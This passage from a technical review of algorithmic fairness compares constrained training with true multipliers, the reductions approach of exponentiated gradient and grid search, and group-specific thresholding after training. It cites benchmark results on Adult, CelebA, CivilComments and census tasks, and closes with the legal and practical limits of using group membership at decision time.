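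Suppose the constraint in the running example is that B's acceptance rate may not exceed A's. With a sigmoid as the smooth version, the smoothed gap is zero, so a method that used it to update both the model and the multiplier would leave the model unchanged. If the multiplier is instead updated with the true gap, which is 0.40, it keeps rising, and training keeps raising A's probabilities relative to B's, past the point where the averages match.

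The updates may never converge to one model. Cotter and colleagues therefore save models during training and build a random classifier that draws one of them for each new person. A linear program finds the best mixture, which needs at most one more model than there are constraints. Cotter and colleagues prove that this mixture nearly satisfies the true constraints, but they compare its accuracy only with models that satisfy the stricter smooth constraints. They give no guarantee for deep networks trained by gradient descent.

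The method was tested on Adult with linear models. The aim was for women, men, Black people and white people each to have a true positive rate of at least 95% of the overall rate. The table shows test results for the two groups that fell short of this without constraints.

| Training | Test error | Women's rate, relative to overall | Black people's rate, relative to overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
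| Smooth constraint for both updates | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| True constraint for the multipliers | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

The smooth constraint overshot the target and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, while the method with true multipliers caused no measurable loss of accuracy. The latter met the 95% target on the training data but narrowly missed it on the test data, because using the true metric in training does not reduce sampling error.

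On CelebA, the method with true multipliers reached a DCA of 1.46, the lowest of any method including FairDRO, at a balanced accuracy of 83.2%, against 85.8% without a fairness term. This result, from Jung and colleagues' own table, doesn't fit their statement that constrained methods failed to find feasible solutions on complex image and text tasks. On CivilComments, the method's DCA was 10.38, against 12.24 without a fairness term, so its success seems to depend on the task.

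### Reducing the problem to ordinary classification

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turn the constraint into costs. For demographic parity with two equal groups, accepting anyone from the favoured group costs an extra δ, and accepting anyone from the other group costs δ less. An ordinary learning algorithm then minimises the total cost. If its probabilities are accurate, it accepts a person when

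p(x) > (1 + δ)/2 in the favoured group, or p(x) > (1 − δ)/2 in the other

With δ = 0.3 in the running example, the thresholds are 0.65 for B and 0.35 for A. Everyone in A is at 0.40, so the new classifier accepts all of A and still accepts 40% of B. With δ below 0.2, no decision changes. No single δ gives parity, but a random mixture that uses the original classifier 60% of the time and the new one 40% of the time accepts 40% of each group. The mixture is right for 70% of people, compared with 65.5% for the lottery that counts as fair under the Rényi penalty and 60% for rejecting everyone.

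The main algorithm, exponentiated gradient, finds such mixtures automatically. In each round it

- trains a classifier with the current costs;
- measures the fairness gaps in its hard decisions;
- raises the multipliers for the constraints it violates.

The final classifier picks at random among the models trained in all the rounds. Training does not need a smooth fairness term. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, notes that the implementation in the Fairlearn library works with any learner that can fit and predict. However, the theory assumes that the learner minimises the weighted number of errors. Logistic regression minimises a weighted logarithmic loss instead, so the method still relies on a surrogate inside the learner.

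Each round is a full training run. Agarwal and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of rounds, but it is extremely loose. With two groups and an optimisation tolerance of 0.05, the bound is about five million rounds to guarantee that each group's acceptance rate is within five points of the overall rate, apart from sampling error. Real runs stop much earlier. Grid search, a version that needs less computation, tries a range of values of δ and keeps one ordinary classifier. With four groups, however, it has to search three dimensions for parity and six for equalised odds, which Agarwal and colleagues say takes too much computation to be practical.

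On four datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, the exponentiated gradient method generally matched or beat earlier methods that alter the data or the decisions. It did less well in Jung and colleagues' tests, where it lowered DCA on Adult only from 6.83 to 6.03, and its DCA of 9.53 on CivilComments had a standard deviation of 6.22 across seeds. It also handles only binary classification, so they could not use it on UTKFace.

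### Setting thresholds after training

The oldest of these alternatives does not change training. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, train the most accurate model they can and then choose a separate threshold for each group. For equal opportunity, the developer picks the thresholds that give both groups the same true positive rate with the fewest errors. These rates are computed from hard decisions, so there is no surrogate gap, and there is no penalty weight λ to tune.

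Equalised odds is harder, because one threshold per group has to equalise two rates. The method may then need two thresholds in a group, with a random decision for anyone who scores between them. Equal opportunity usually needs no randomness if the scores are spread out smoothly. But in the running example everyone in A has the same score, so the only way to match B's true positive rate of 0.85 is to accept 85% of A at random.

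The example also shows that equalised odds can reduce accuracy. The score does not help predict who in A would repay, so any rule based on it accepts A's repayers and non-repayers at the same rate. Equalised odds then requires the rule to accept B's repayers and non-repayers at that rate too. The best remaining classifier rejects everyone and is right 60% of the time, although the original score was right for 88% of B. Hardt and colleagues see this loss as an incentive, because a lender whose profits depend on the worst-predicted group has a reason to collect better data about that group.

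They also prove that if the score is close to the best possible estimate of the true label from the features and the group, then thresholding it performs nearly as well as the best fair classifier. The distance between the two scores is the largest difference in their acceptance rates at any threshold, within any combination of group and label. If this distance is 0.02, the extra error is at most 2√2 × 0.02, or about 5.7 percentage points. For a poor score the theorem guarantees little, and researchers have constructed cases in which thresholding is far from optimal.

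### Do thresholds match fairness-aware training?

Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that earlier papers underrated thresholding because they compared exact equality after thresholding with approximate equality from other methods, and often gave the new method a better underlying model.

To remove both problems, they trained 1,000 models on each of five census prediction tasks, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method with 50 random settings each. They then "unprocessed" every model by choosing the group thresholds that gave the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. Finally, they took the most accurate model and reset its thresholds for each permitted level of equalised odds violation, in steps of one percentage point.

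On all five tasks, with race as the sensitive attribute, the thresholded model matched or beat all 1,000 others at every level of fairness, within 95% confidence intervals. The result also held with two groups instead of four, and on a medical survey. Exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to fit as the ordinary model.

This is strong evidence for tables of personal records, but it does not test the covariance, Rényi or HSIC penalties. The training-time methods were the two reductions and a fairness-constrained version of gradient-boosted trees. In three of the five tasks, the most accurate model came from a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt read this as a sign that the fairness method had found better scores, to which thresholds could then be applied.

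They did not test images or text, where a network's scores may be much further from the best possible. Veldanda and colleagues' CelebA experiments suggest that the training method can matter for images. Even with a separate threshold for each group, their widest network made fewer errors after training with an MMD penalty and early stopping than after ordinary training, though early stopping may account for some of the gain.

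A 2026 benchmark by Angelozzi and Arcolezi supports Cruz and Hardt's finding on tabular data. It scored each result by its distance from perfect accuracy (or F1) and a zero fairness gap. Across 11,088 matched comparisons, methods that adjust a finished model's decisions came closer than the two reductions 79.2% of the time, and closer than methods that alter the data 72.8% of the time. Their average lead over the reductions was only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

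The test favoured the adjustment methods in two ways. They used real held-out records, while the models trained on synthetic data with privacy noise, although the ranking stayed the same when the adjustments used privatised records instead. The score also took the better of two adjustment methods and left out a third, less reliable one. The advantage covers only parity and equal opportunity. Taken together, fairness methods widened the gap in overall accuracy between groups by about two points on average.

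### Knowing the group at decision time

Using separate thresholds requires knowing each person's group when the decision is made, and Agarwal and colleagues object that this information may not be available then. A bank may never have asked for an applicant's ethnicity, and a photograph has no gender label.

Using the attribute may also be unlawful. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Whether a model's score counts as such a test is a legal question, but an employer who sets different thresholds for men and women clearly risks breaking this rule. Penalties, FairDRO and the reductions need the attribute only during training.

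That difference is smaller than it looks. In the running example, the reduction accepts everyone in A at a probability of 0.40 because no one in B has that probability, so the features reveal the group. A model that never sees the group label can still learn to treat the groups differently through income, postcode or occupation. When the features reveal the group less clearly, the model can do this less and should lose more accuracy for the same fairness. The experiments of Agarwal and colleagues don't measure how much more, because they gave every method the group label at decision time to keep the comparison fair.
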